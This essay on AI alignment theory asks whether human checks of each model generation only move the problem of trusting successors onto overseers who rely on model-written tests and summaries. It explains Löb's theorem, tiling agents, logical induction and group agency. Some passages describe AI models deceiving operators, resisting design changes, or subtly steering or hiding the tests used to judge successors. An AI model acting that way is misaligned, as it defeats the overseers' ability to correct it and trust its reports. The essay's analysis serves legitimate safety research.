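# Whether Human Oversight Relocates or Removes the Problem of Trusting Successors

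## Successor trust and the proposal that people check each generation

Successor trust is the problem of deciding whether to rely on an agent that one builds, changes or approves, and that will act after the decision is made. AI laboratories face this problem when they decide whether to release a new model. Suppose a laboratory's engineers will use the model to write training code for the next one, and its safety staff will use it to invent test cases and to read the next model's outputs, which contain far more text than people can read. If the model is subtly bad at this work, or steers it towards goals that nobody chose, the fault will appear both in the next model and in the tests that should have caught it. So when the staff decide whether to release this model, they also decide part of how they will judge the next one.

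The case is invented, but Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, shares the ambition behind it. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes the company on "compute multipliers", which are methods that get more out of the same computing power. Anthropic expects that Claude "will be able to discover compute multipliers entirely by itself" and that their number will therefore grow faster and faster.

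A successor is any system that acts after the predecessor that built, modified or approved it. The predecessor can be a person, an organisation or an AI. A check is a decision by people, usually after tests, on whether to train a new model generation further, use it or release it. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that the well-known reasons people have to fear systems more capable than themselves apply just as well to an AI considering whether to improve itself. He allows that some AIs might fail to notice the danger and that others might first solve the problem of controlling their successors. But if he is right about the reasons, human and AI predecessors face the same difficulty.

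### Approving a design without knowing its moves

When a successor is better than its predecessor at a task, the predecessor cannot approve it by working out exactly what it will do and judging the result. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, explains why with the example of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making the same moves, so programmers who want a program that plays better than they do must give up on foreseeing its exact moves. The principle, named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, is that an agent building another agent must usually approve the design without knowing exactly what the new agent will do.

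Deep Blue's programmers had good grounds for running it even though they couldn't predict its exact moves. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* describes how they reasoned about the way the program searched the tree of possible moves and replies, and so reached an abstract but well-justified belief that it was trying to win and was going about it effectively. As a chess program gets stronger, its makers can be more confident that it will win, even though they become less able to predict its next move.

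Formal work on successors turns this into a rule that a predecessor's reasoning may mention the successor's actions only inside quantifiers, as in "for every action the successor might take, such-and-such holds". The predecessor can try to establish that its successor will take an action only after finding that the action serves the goal, but it cannot base its approval on a list of the actions.

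A reader of the Arbital entry objected that people could predict Deep Blue's every move by working through its computation with pen and paper, though much more slowly. The objection is fair in that the principle needs a limit on time and machine help, and the reader granted that the calculation would take an unfeasibly long time by hand. A laboratory with a release date works under such a limit. Even a perfect simulation only gives the program's move on a given board, and the programmers did not know which boards Kasparov would present. A laboratory likewise does not know what its users will ask, or what the model will come across once it starts work on the next model.

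In one respect, the predecessor has an easier task in the chess example than in the present case, because Deep Blue's programmers had written its search procedure and could reason from it. A language model comes out of training as billions of numbers that nobody wrote and that researchers can interpret only in part. The laboratory still needs an abstract belief about what the model is trying to do, but most of the evidence for that belief has to come from the model's behavior in tests.

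The same reasoning applies within a single agent. A chess player that could reflect on its own workings would not spend another minute thinking if it expected the extra thoughts to be aimed at losing. It must decide this without knowing what those thoughts will be, since otherwise it would already have had them. Here the predecessor and successor are the same player a minute apart. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) calls the agent deciding whether to rely on another the trustor, and the agent relied on the trustee. The trustor trusts the trustee if it would rather not modify the trustee when given the chance. Trust therefore depends on which modifications are available. The definition applies to any two agents, including an AI and its later versions, people and an AI, or an AI and the people who might want to shut it down.

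### Why the problem seemed to need a theory

The question took its present shape at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation that works on the theory of AI safety. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff circulated a draft paper on AIs that approve the construction of agents very similar to themselves, including in their goals. The announcement of the draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, explains why they looked to something like mathematical proof. An AI that rewrites itself many times must avoid an independent chance of disaster at each rewrite, because even a 1% chance each time leaves only about a 37% chance of getting through a hundred rewrites. Statistical testing measures average performance on sample problems and leaves such a chance in place, so it is poorly suited to changes where one mistake could be catastrophic,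 such as changes to the code that represents the AI's goals. If its axioms are true, a proof carries no comparable risk at each step.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did not expect a real AI to work this way. They defended the research with another comparison to chess, arguing that knowing how to play perfectly with unlimited computing power is far from knowing how to build Deep Blue, but that somebody who cannot describe even the unlimited player is confused about the game. One commenter on the announcement objected that so many different models of a self-improving AI were possible that work on any one of them would probably prove irrelevant, and that one might as well take the Chinese economy as the model. The reply was that a formal account of an economy that builds another economy while its basic prices stay constant would be interesting too, and that a first formalism is useful because it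 lets researchers state precisely what it cannot do. This is a good defence of the research as a starting point, but it does not establish that a laboratory needs the finished theory before it can safely go ahead.

Two years later Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares made the general case. According to the abstract in MIRI's *New report*, an agent's reasoning about its future versions has to be reliable even if those versions are far more intelligent than it is. They argued that the standard model of rational choice, in which an agent maximises expected utility, fails to reflect Vinge's principle. They instead studied agents that use formal proofs, which they considered the best formal model then available, though they thought real agents were unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats the difficulty as part of a broader one. An agent that is part of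 the world it acts on has to reason about itself as one more physical system, whose parts can be modified and can work at cross purposes. That description also fits a laboratory fairly well.

One proposal is that people test the first AI very thoroughly and let it take over from there. *Trustworthy automated philosophy*, a post from the same research programme, accepts much of this idea but explains what remains worrying about it. Suppose the first AI reasons about as well as a team of clever people, and a few dozen large improvements follow. People can have it prove theorems and ask mathematicians to review them, but they cannot directly test how well it reasons when it examines agents several generations on, which are themselves examining further agents. The author did not expect to follow that reasoning in detail, and "can't just observe the outcome of a hundred different intelligence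 explosions" (runs of self-improvement that carry AI far beyond human ability). Some kinds of bad reasoning might also appear too rarely for tests to catch, or only after a smarter successor's thoughts had prompted them.

### Letting people decide at every generation

The proposal that people check each generation does not require the AI to be able to trust its own successors. After each round of training, people test the new model, compare it with the last one, and decide whether to continue with it. If a generation turns out badly, they can withdraw it and try again. They judge only one generation at a time, so nobody has to prove anything about the whole chain in advance. The AI does not need a sound theory of its own later versions either, because people decide whether to approve them.

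Much practical work on AI safety may rest on this proposal without stating it. A commenter in the thread *An important thing that the AGI alignment field never understood* suggested that researchers who align present-day models often assume that humans will stay in charge of how a more general AI updates its goals and beliefs. The commenter thought the approach viable but wanted its supporters to be more explicit about it. The assumption matters because, as the thread's opening post argues, when a mind keeps changing deeply under the pressure of strong goals, a property such as "this machine doesn't kill all humans" lasts only if something makes it last. Under the proposal, a person with the authority to refuse the next version does this.

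A check also needs something to measure. *Research agenda*, a plan for supervising AIs that improve AIs, focuses on methods for tracking how a language model's behaviour drifts, and on benchmarks for how stably a model can modify itself by training on its own data. These are meant to detect undesirable behaviour that each round amplifies a little. Such measurements are less useful if the model works against them. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* warns that most goals would give a capable agent incentives to deceive its operators and resist changes to its design, and it lists getting the agent to cooperate with programmers who want to improve it as an unsolved problem. Human checks therefore still depend on the model being disposed to let people see what they are approving.

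The theorem prover Milawa shows what an outside judge can achieve. It starts with a small verifier, a program that accepts or rejects proofs. A user can replace the verifier with one that works in a more powerful language, given a proof that the new verifier will output only theorems that the old one could also have output. A comment under *Trustworthy automated philosophy* explains how Milawa avoids the usual problem of self-trust. The code that replaces the verifier is in a protected layer that no replacement changes, so no verifier has to prove anything about that code. The commenter suggested that a protected layer that only humans can modify could probably work for an AI that helps programmers with low-level tasks, but thought it would be very problematic for an AI that acts in the world.

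People who check every generation would serve the same role as Milawa's protected layer, but only if they stay fixed while the models change.

### What the relocation claim says

According to the relocation claim, the people who check each generation do not stay fixed. In the laboratory of the opening example, the staff who judge the next model will use test cases and summaries that the present model wrote. Their sense of what a normal output looks like will come partly from months of working with it. The staff and the tools they rely on form a composite overseer, which has successors of its own. When the staff approve the next model, they approve part of the overseer that will carry out the following check, and they cannot predict that overseer's verdicts in detail any more than they can predict the model's actions. In the terms of Demski and colleagues, the overseer before the release is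 the trustor and the overseer after it is the trustee. On this view, human checks move the problem of trusting successors to the overseer without removing it.

The opposing view is that people have never had or needed a guarantee of their own future judgment. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, writes in Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem* that people trust themselves, to the extent that they do, because they have observed their own trustworthiness. An overseer could rely on its later judgment in the same way, treating it as evidence but recognizing that new evidence might overturn it.

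Whether these positions conflict depends on which problem is said to return with the overseer. Strong relocation is the thesis that the logical obstacle to self-trust returns. That obstacle comes from Löb's theorem, which limits what a formal system can prove about its own proofs, so the strong thesis holds only if the overseer's approvals resemble proofs closely enough for the theorem to apply. Weak relocation is the thesis that a practical need returns, the need for well-founded trust in the overseer's next state. This thesis holds even if the theorem does not apply, as long as the overseer changes, the change can affect its verdicts, and the people who permit the change cannot foresee the effect in detail.

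An argument can defeat the strong relocation thesis without defeating the weak one. Showing that a release committee does not reason by proof within a fixed system would undermine strong relocation, but the committee would still have to find out whether its new testing tool misses the faults it most needs to see. The strong thesis is also open to challenge because the importance of the logical obstacle is in dispute even for AI successors. A researcher replying in *Seeking collaborators* has lost interest in the Löbian approach because probabilistic results seem strong enough. Evidence that laboratories use older models to test newer ones, meanwhile, supports weak relocation but gives no reason to believe the strong version.

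The two theses also differ in what a laboratory could do about the problem. If strong relocation were true, a longer record of good decisions would not remove the obstacle, because the obstacle would be a theorem. Weak relocation allows for degrees of trust. Before the release, the staff could set aside test cases that people wrote without the model's help, and later compare the verdicts they reach with its help and without it. Agreement would give them some reason to trust the changed overseer, and any disagreements would show which cases to investigate. Christiano's account of self-trust counts directly against the strong thesis, because he denies that human confidence ever had the form of a proof. How strongly it counts against the weak thesis depends on how well the staff's record with their old tools predicts their judgment with the new ones.

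## What a reasoner can prove or believe about its later self

In 1955 the logician Martin Löb published the theorem behind strong relocation. It rules out one step of reasoning for reasoners that meet certain conditions, but it doesn't rule out self-trust in general.

In MIRI's interview *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems*, Fallenstein explains the difficulty with a toy model. An AI takes an action only if it can prove that the action leads to a good outcome. It considers replacing itself with a new version that follows the same rule. The AI reasons that the new version will act only when it has proved the outcome good, so the outcome will be good. The AI's designers would accept this argument, since they trust the proof system they gave it. But the argument goes from "the new version has proved that the action is good" to "the action is good", and the Löbian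 obstacle is that, by Löb's theorem, the AI can't justify that step in general.

### The step that Löb's theorem blocks

Let T be a formal theory, which is a list of axioms together with rules for deriving further sentences from them. T must contain enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs. Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, is enough, because a proof is a finite string of symbols and numbers can encode such strings. The Greek letters φ (phi) and ψ (psi) stand for any sentences in T's language. The rest of the notation is short:

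- T ⊢ φ means that φ has a proof from T's axioms.
- □φ is the sentence "φ has a proof from T's axioms", written in T's own language, so that proofs in T can mention it.
- φ → ψ means "if φ, then ψ".

The AI's reasoning relies on the step □φ → φ, which means that if T proves φ, then φ is true. A reasoner with formal self-trust could prove this for every φ. But by Löb's theorem, if T ⊢ (□φ → φ), then T ⊢ φ. So unless T proves φ, it cannot prove that its own proofs of φ would be reliable.

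Call the predecessor A and the successor B, and let both take an action b only if T ⊢ Good(b), where Good(b) is the sentence that b leads to a good outcome. By studying B's design, A can prove that if B takes b, then □Good(b). To approve B, A must prove that if B takes b, then Good(b). A could get from the first statement to the second with □Good(b) → Good(b), but it can prove this only for actions that T already proves good. To prove it for every action, T would have to prove that all possible actions are good, including the harmful ones. A could instead prove in advance that each of B's actions is good, but by Vinge's principle it usually can't foresee them.

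Suppose, for instance, that B will see a whole number on a screen and can choose whether to press a button. Pressing the button does good if the number is prime and harm if it isn't. B searches for a proof in T that the number is prime, and presses the button if it finds one. A doesn't know which number will appear.

If the number is 7, A has no difficulty, because T has a short proof that 7 is prime and so also proves "if T proves that 7 is prime, then 7 is prime". If the number is 4, A needs the sentence "if T proves that 4 is prime, then 4 is prime". Since T proves that 4 is not prime, this amounts to "T does not prove that 4 is prime", and therefore to "T is consistent", because a theory that proved both would prove everything. By Löb's theorem, T could prove the sentence only if it also proved that 4 is prime. So if T is consistent, A cannot prove that B will leave the button alone when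 the screen displays a 4, although anyone who trusts T knows that it will. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency. If B gave up its search after a fixed number of steps, A could check every proof that B might find, but A would then have done all of B's thinking in advance.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses just three facts about □. If T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ □φ, which logicians call necessitation. If T proves φ → ψ and proves φ, it proves ψ, and T can verify this about itself: □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ), known as axiom K. Finally, if T proves φ, then T proves that it proves φ, and T can verify this too: □φ → □□φ, known as axiom 4. Gödel's method of encoding sentences as numbers also lets one construct, for any φ, a sentence L that is equivalent in T to □L → φ, so that L amounts to "if T proves this very sentence, then φ".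 T then proves each of the following lines:

1. L → (□L → φ), from the construction of L.
2. □L → □(□L → φ), from line 1 by necessitation and axiom K.
3. □L → (□□L → □φ), from line 2 by axiom K.
4. □L → □φ, from line 3, since □L gives □□L by axiom 4.
5. □L → φ, from line 4, if T also proves □φ → φ.
6. L, because line 5 is equivalent to L, and therefore □L, by necessitation.
7. φ, from lines 5 and 6.

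Only line 5 uses the assumption that T proves □φ → φ. The derivation doesn't depend on what φ is about, or even on □ meaning "provable". The same result holds for any notion that satisfies the three rules, in a language that can express sentences like L.

### Weaker successors and other escapes

An agent can get around Löb's theorem by building successors that use weaker theories. In this series, T₀ is T. T₁ adds to T₀, as new axioms, the sentences "if T₀ proves φ, then φ" for every φ, including general formulas with numbers filled in. T₂ adds the same sentences about T₁, and so on. The theorem allows this because each theory's new axioms cover only proofs in the theory below it. An agent that uses T₁₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉, which can approve one that uses T₈. The agent that uses T₀ has no weaker theory in the series for its successor, so the chain ends there.

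Starting with a stronger theory only postpones the end. An agent could begin with a theory that justifies trust in T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on without limit, but its successor would have to use one particular theory from the series, say the millionth, and a million steps would remain. Logicians can extend the numbering past the finite numbers with ordinals, but every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

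The successors also lose mathematical ability. A standard example is the hydra game, in which a player chops heads off a branching monster that grows new ones after each blow. The player always wins eventually, whatever the order of the chops. For each height of monster, Peano arithmetic proves that the player wins, but it doesn't prove that the player wins at every height. With Peano arithmetic as T₀, T₁ does prove the general statement, because it can move from "T₀ has a proof for each height" to "it is true for each height". An agent that hands over to a weaker successor gives up results of this kind, even though the chain is meant to produce more capable successors.

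Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted chains of theories that never end and never drop below a given strength. Reversing the direction of the chain fails in its simplest form, where T₀ asserts that whatever T₁ proves is true, T₁ asserts the same of T₂, and so on upward forever. The theories differ only in their numbering, so T₀ can take any of its own proofs, raise all the numbers by one, and conclude that T₁ proves the corresponding sentence. Since T₀ asserts that whatever T₁ proves is true, it also asserts this of its own proofs, and by Löb's theorem it then proves everything.

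Their repair lets an agent using the theory at level n trust the next theory only if the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, the usual axioms of set theory. If ZF is consistent, every number passes, and T₀ can verify this for any given number, but it can't prove that all numbers pass. This stops it from raising the numbers in its own proofs. Unfortunately, these theories also prove that some number fails, so an agent that uses one is certain that set theory is inconsistent.

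Their other construction gives the theory a symbol for a whole number whose value the agent doesn't know. As long as the number is above zero, the agent may accept what its successor proves, with the number lowered by one. Someone outside the system can choose as large a number as they like, so the chain of successors can be as long as they like, but nobody has explained what a real agent would take this number to measure. The announcement, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, says that such technical methods only partially address the underlying puzzles. It calls the extension to probability and expected utility very crude, and leaves open how a self-modifying agent that reasons with probabilities should make decisions.

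Nik Weaver replied to the draft within months in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013). He replaces provability with a weaker notion, assertibility, for which a theory can in effect affirm its own soundness. This solves the case in which one agent accepts another's judgment that a particular action is permitted, but it doesn't directly solve the harder case in which the first agent gives the second a general permission to act. Weaver therefore suggests allowing the second agent to think but not to act. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

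### Trusting a later belief

The agents discussed so far rely only on proofs and do not assign probabilities. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with the observation, also from 2013, that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, although he did not derive a positive result about trust from it. In the MIRI interview, Fallenstein agreed that any practical AI will have to use probabilities, but she pointed out that Löb's theorem belongs to a family of results about self-reference, along with Turing's proof that no program can decide for every program whether it will run forever. Similar arguments apply to simple-minded kinds of probabilistic reasoning, so she thought it unlikely that the difficulty would disappear by itself.

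Philosophers had already asked how a person's present degrees of belief should relate to their future ones. In 1984 Bas van Fraassen proposed the reflection principle:

P(A given that my later credence in A is x) = x

Here P is my present credence, or degree of belief, A is any claim, and x is a number between 0 and 1. If I learn only that tomorrow I will be 80% confident of rain at the weekend, I should be 80% confident of it now. Under this principle, people should treat their future selves as experts.

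If an ideal reasoner changes her mind only by learning new evidence, and knows this about herself, her present credence is an average of the credences she might end up with. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a murder inquiry in *Logical Induction* (2016). A detective who knows that tomorrow's evidence will convince her of Miss Scarlet's guilt is already convinced today. Suppose instead that she is waiting for a laboratory test that is as likely to come back positive as negative. If she would be 90% confident of Miss Scarlet's guilt after a positive result and 30% confident after a negative one, she should be 60% confident now.

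The principle fails for someone who is about to take a drug that impairs judgment. Suppose a woman at a party can predict that, in an hour, the drug will make her 99% confident of driving home without an accident. Reflection requires her to be that confident now, but she ought to give her keys to a friend, because her later confidence will come from the drug and be unrelated to how well she can drive.

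Ordinary forgetting is enough to make Reflection fail. I am certain today of what I had for lunch, and in a year I will have no idea, but that is no reason to doubt it now. Reflection is therefore sound only when one expects the change of mind to come from evidence and competent reasoning, without loss of what one knew before. Before applying it, a reasoner must form a view about the process that will produce the later belief.

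### What logical induction guarantees

Ordinary probability theory assumes a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. But real reasoners change their minds just by thinking longer, as when a mathematician becomes more confident in a conjecture before anyone has proved it. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes what good reasoning of this kind might look like by comparing it to a stock market. Each logical sentence φ has a share that pays $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise, and the reasoner's probability for φ on a given day is the price at which it will buy or sell the share. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trading strategy that risks only a limited amount can earn unlimited profits from it over time.

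This single condition has consequences for self-trust. If the price of some sequence of shares predictably rose between today and a later day, a trader could keep buying early and selling late. A logical inductor therefore learns not to expect its beliefs to move in a direction that it can already foresee. The stronger result in *Logical Induction* carries the name Self-Trust. Write Pₙ(φₙ) for the price of a sentence φₙ on day n, Eₙ for the inductor's expectation on day n, and m for a later day that depends on n. For probabilities pₙ, the theorem is:

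Eₙ( 1(φₙ) × Ind(Pₘ(φₙ) > pₙ) ) ≳ pₙ × Eₙ( Ind(Pₘ(φₙ) > pₙ) )

The term 1(φₙ) equals 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false. The term Ind(…) equals 0 if the later price is no higher than pₙ, and rises smoothly to 1 as the price passes pₙ by a small margin. The sign ≳ means "at least as large as, apart from an error that shrinks to nothing as n grows". Suppose the inductor assigns a 10% chance that its later price for φ will be clearly above 95 cents. Then it must now assign at least about a 9.5% chance that this happens and φ is true. Roughly, even if the inductor currently considers φ unlikely, learning that it will later be more than 95% confident of φ would make it at least 95% confident right away.

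This is close to van Fraassen's principle, and the inductor gets it without a proof that its own reasoning is sound. It treats the consistency of T similarly. In the button example, A could not prove that T has no proof that 4 is prime. For any length it can compute, a logical inductor that reasons from T learns from experience with T to assign a probability close to 1 to the claim that T has no proof of a contradiction shorter than that length. It never becomes certain that no such proof of any length exists. The bounded claim seems to be the one that matters for an agent that will only ever meet proofs of finite length.

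Fallenstein's expectation about self-reference is partly right. Let φ be the sentence "on the later day I will give φ a probability below 50%". If the inductor learns that its later probability for φ will be exactly 50%, it can deduce that φ is false, so it rightly does not trust its later self. The theorem uses an indicator that rises smoothly because such cases would make it false with a sharp cut-off. The exception is narrow, though, because if the inductor learns only that its later probability will be extremely close to 50%, it still gives φ a probability of about 50%. For a reasoner that relies on proof, a similar kind of sentence rules out general self-trust altogether.

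The theorem is limited in two ways. First, it describes the long run and doesn't establish when the error becomes small, and as Demski and colleagues point out, a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. Second, it applies only if the later self runs the same algorithm and has thought for longer. It doesn't cover a later self whose algorithm somebody has changed, so it offers no protection against the equivalent of the drug.

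### Agents that could modify themselves and would rather not

Demski and colleagues say that an agent that can rewrite itself trusts its later self if it prefers to leave that self unchanged. They distinguish the agent at the moment of a single decision from the agent as a series of such moments. A set of properties tiles if the agent at earlier moments prefers not to change its later self in ways that could remove those properties. A property usually can't tile alone. For example, if the argument that an agent will stay honest relies on its being cautious, its caution must persist too.

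Their theorems concern updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. A UDT agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would face. In the standard example, a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that sees heads and reasons from there will keep its money. Before the flip, the same agent would have preferred a policy of paying, since that gains $45 on average. It therefore doesn't trust its later self and would bind it to pay if it could, whereas a UDT agent pays without being bound.

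The theory has two versions. UDT 1.1 chooses a whole policy at once, meaning a complete table of what to do in each possible situation. The first theorem is that a UDT 1.1 agent never strictly prefers a policy that involves modifying itself. The proof assumes only fairness, meaning that a policy's value depends on the agent's outward behavior and not on how the agent arrives at it. For every policy that includes self-modification, another produces the same outward behavior without it. By fairness the two are equally good, so the agent gains nothing by modifying itself. The paper describes this result as unsatisfying, because a single calculation settles everything and the agent at one time never has to trust itself at another. Choosing a whole policy at once also conflicts with Vinge's principle, since a powerful agent can't work out all its future actions in one go.

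UDT 1.0 chooses one action at a time, which is more realistic than choosing a whole policy, but its choices can be poorly coordinated. Suppose an agent must choose between a red and a green button twice, and loses its memory of the first choice before making the second. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it believes it pressed red the first time, it will press red again and get $5 instead of $10. Such an agent would have a reason to turn itself into one that chooses whole policies.

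The second theorem excludes such cases by assuming coordination as well as fairness. Coordination means that if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each action in that policy looks at least as good to the agent as the one it would actually take. Under these assumptions, a UDT 1.0 agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. If it did, fairness would imply that a policy with the same outward behavior but no self-modification is just as good overall. Coordination would then imply that this policy's action in the present situation looks at least as good to the agent as modifying itself, which contradicts the strict preference.

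The proof is valid, but the paper objects that it relies too heavily on the coordination assumption. The agent trusts itself because of a "bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good", not because of how it decides. The objection is serious because the theorem was meant to explain how an agent could come to trust itself.

They offer a third theorem in response. It assumes that each self-modification can change the agent's response to only one situation and can't force further modifications, and that changing a response this way is worth as much as having responded that way all along. The agent knows that it will follow the UDT 1.0 rule but not which actions the rule will pick, and it expects its best choices in two situations to fit together. It also has "faith in joint argmax", which means that it values "whatever the best pair of choices turns out to be"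 at least as highly as it would value that pair if it were told what the pair was.

Again the agent has no reason to modify itself, and this time it reaches that conclusion by reasoning about how it makes decisions. The authors still see weaknesses. The last assumption is like knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, which comes close to violating Vinge's principle. The agent must also form expectations about its own expectations, which creates further difficulties. The authors call their results mathematical sketches and would like to rebuild them for agents that are uncertain about the outcomes of their own calculations, starting from logical induction. An earlier attempt in that direction did not produce a tiling theorem.

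*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* addresses that problem by weakening the assumption. The agent may misjudge the value of its best choices, as long as the average size of its errors approaches zero as it learns. This is more plausible than assuming exact knowledge at every moment. But the average can approach zero even if large errors keep occurring at longer and longer intervals, and one large error about an irreversible modification could do lasting harm.

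Demski wrote that he had lost interest in the Löbian approach because probabilistic results seem strong enough. He also finds that the probabilistic solutions look much less suspicious than the logical ones, and thinks that maximizing expected value better describes how agents act. Trying to prove that every action is safe now seems to him a worse plan than proving safety properties of the whole system and proving that those properties tile. He still expects reasoning like Löb's to matter for cooperation between agents. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) still cites the Löbian obstacle as the reason a system cannot fully certify a successor, and then requires only approximate trust over a limited period.

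### Overseers that do not reason by proof

Löb's theorem is about proof, but its argument can also affect an overseer that merely believes things. According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), the standard logics of knowledge and belief, on which most models of agency in philosophy, game theory and computer science rely, also become inconsistent once they can express self-referential sentences. The derivation above shows why. If □φ means "the agent knows φ", these logics accept the three rules and also include the axiom "if the agent knows φ, then φ", so Löb's argument proves every φ. For belief, a weaker axiom is enough, that the agent never believes a contradiction. This is equivalent to "if the agent believes a contradiction, then the contradiction is true", from which Löb's argument proves the contradiction. The paper also constructs two logics that avoid this result and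 still describe a defensible, human-like kind of knowledge and belief.

The staff of a laboratory avoid the theorem more easily, because they don't satisfy the rules it assumes. People fail to draw many of the conclusions that follow from what they believe, which breaks axiom K, and they don't always notice what they believe, which breaks axiom 4. So the theorem doesn't stop them from trusting their later judgment. This doesn't show that their judgment deserves trust, since a careless reasoner can avoid the theorem in the same way. The obstacle could return if an overseer approved models only on formal proof and let its proof system approve its own replacement, though such systems have ways of managing it. Chains of weaker theories have no obvious counterpart in a committee, because a committee doesn't reason from a list of axioms that could be shortened.

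The reflection principle applies much more directly, because it needs only degrees of belief. Suppose the staff expect that after six months with a new testing tool they will be 95% confident that the next model is safe. If the tool only lets them examine more of the model's outputs, this expectation is a good reason to be confident now. If the tool might hide the outputs that would worry them most, it resembles the drug, and their later confidence is much weaker evidence that the model is safe. The principle gives them a precise question to ask about the change, but they can't use it to determine which kind of tool they have.

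Logical induction supports the idea that a reasoner can trust its later conclusions without proving itself sound, but its theorem doesn't carry over to a committee. The theorem covers one fixed algorithm over an endless series of questions, while a laboratory makes a limited number of releases and replaces parts of its overseer between them. Fallenstein says in the MIRI interview that when people change their minds, even about deep commitments, the basic design of their brains stays the same. That is some reassurance about the people on the committee, but not about their software, which the next model may replace entirely.

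A committee can sensibly ask, in the terms of Demski and colleagues, whether it would want to change the committee that will decide after the release. Their theorems are harder to apply, because they assume an agent with one set of goals and one set of probabilities, which several people who disagree may not have. They also assume fairness, meaning that the outcome depends only on what the overseer decides and not on how it decides. That assumption would fail if a regulator penalized a laboratory for leaving a verdict to a model, even where its staff would have reached the same verdict.

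The paper's remark about learning agents may be more useful to an overseer than its theorems. An agent can't learn from experience how good a modification is if the modification permanently changes its behavior, because it never sees all the consequences. A laboratory that abandons its old testing methods when it adopts new ones is in a similar position, since it can no longer compare its new verdicts with those the old methods would have given.

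## When people and their tools count as one agent

According to the relocation claim, the overseer after a release is the successor of the overseer before it. This is easy to follow with a single overseer, because the same person judges this model today and the next one in six months. With a composite overseer, in which several people work with software and perhaps an AI model, it is less clear which of these are part of the overseer. If only the people are, the overseer may be much the same after the release, and the new model is another tool they use. If the AI model is also part of the overseer, the overseer changes when the people start using the new one.

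Philosophers disagree about where a person ends and a tool begins, and about whether a group is more than its members. Both debates offer ways to define a composite overseer, but the relocation claim requires less than philosophers in either debate try to establish.

### A notebook as part of a mind

*The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) gives the best-known argument for counting tools as part of a mind. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he wants to remember in a notebook he carries everywhere. He hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, looks up the address in his notebook and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is sound, recalls the address and walks there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto likewise believed it before he opened the notebook, since the notebook does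 for him what memory does for her.

Clark and Chalmers thought that only some tools belong to their users' minds. Otto's notebook qualifies because he always has it with him, can consult it easily, automatically accepts what he reads there, and wrote its entries because he had consciously accepted them at the time. They were less sure about the last requirement, since people may acquire some beliefs without consciously accepting them.

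Laboratory staff may rely on a model's summaries of test results, which are always at hand and easy to consult. Some reviewers accept the summaries automatically, while others open the transcripts behind each one and treat it like a report from a colleague. By Clark and Chalmers's standard, the less the staff check the model, the stronger the case for calling it part of their minds. But the summaries fail the standard's last requirement, because nobody on the staff had accepted their contents before the model wrote them. It is as if somebody else wrote in Otto's notebook every night. Otto would follow the new entries, so he would have good reason to care who wrote them, whether or not the notebook was part of his mind.

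Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, two of the main critics, object that a tool can constantly influence someone's thinking without being part of it. They also hold that thoughts have meaning on their own, whereas marks in a notebook have meaning only because people read them in a certain way. Robert Rupert prefers the more modest view that thinking happens inside the organism but depends heavily on its surroundings. He argues that this view explains the same behaviour and lets psychologists keep studying human memory as one kind of thing, with patterns of error that notebooks don't share.

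These may be good objections to the extended mind, but they do little to weaken the relocation claim. On Rupert's view, Otto still reaches the museum only if the notebook is right. Adams and Aizawa accept that tools influence thought and deny only that this influence makes the tools part of thought. On any of these views, if a different summary would have led the staff to a different verdict, they should care about the quality of the summaries.

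### A committee as an agent

In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit define an agent as something that represents how things are, has goals, and can act on the two together. A group can be an agent if it forms its own judgments and goals and keeps them consistent enough to act on, and majority voting does not guarantee that consistency.

Suppose a committee of three agrees to release a model if and only if the tests were good enough to find a serious fault and the model passed them. Ana thinks both conditions are met. Ben trusts the tests but thinks the model failed one that matters, and Chloe thinks the model passed but the tests were too weak. Two of the three accept that the tests were good enough, two accept that the model passed, and two oppose the release. If the committee decides every question by majority, it accepts both conditions but votes against the release,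 even though it had agreed to release the model if both were met.

List and Pettit showed in 2002 that this is a general difficulty for procedures that decide each question only by the members' views on that question and treat all members and questions alike. A committee can avoid it by voting only on the two conditions and accepting what follows. The committee then releases the model, although two of its three members oppose release. List and Pettit treat cases like this as a reason to say the group has its own view, since nobody could infer the committee's view on release from its members' views on release.

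Lars Moen objects in *Eliminating Group Agency* (2023) that members can vote strategically. If Ben knows the procedure, he can block the release by voting that the tests were too weak, even though he does not believe it. Anyone who read the minutes as the beliefs of a single agent would conclude that the committee distrusted its tests. The objection matters for oversight because judging whether a verdict is sound requires knowing how the members reached it. But it does not address the members' tools either. If all three members learned how the model performed from the same AI-written summary, an error in it could mislead all of them, however they vote.

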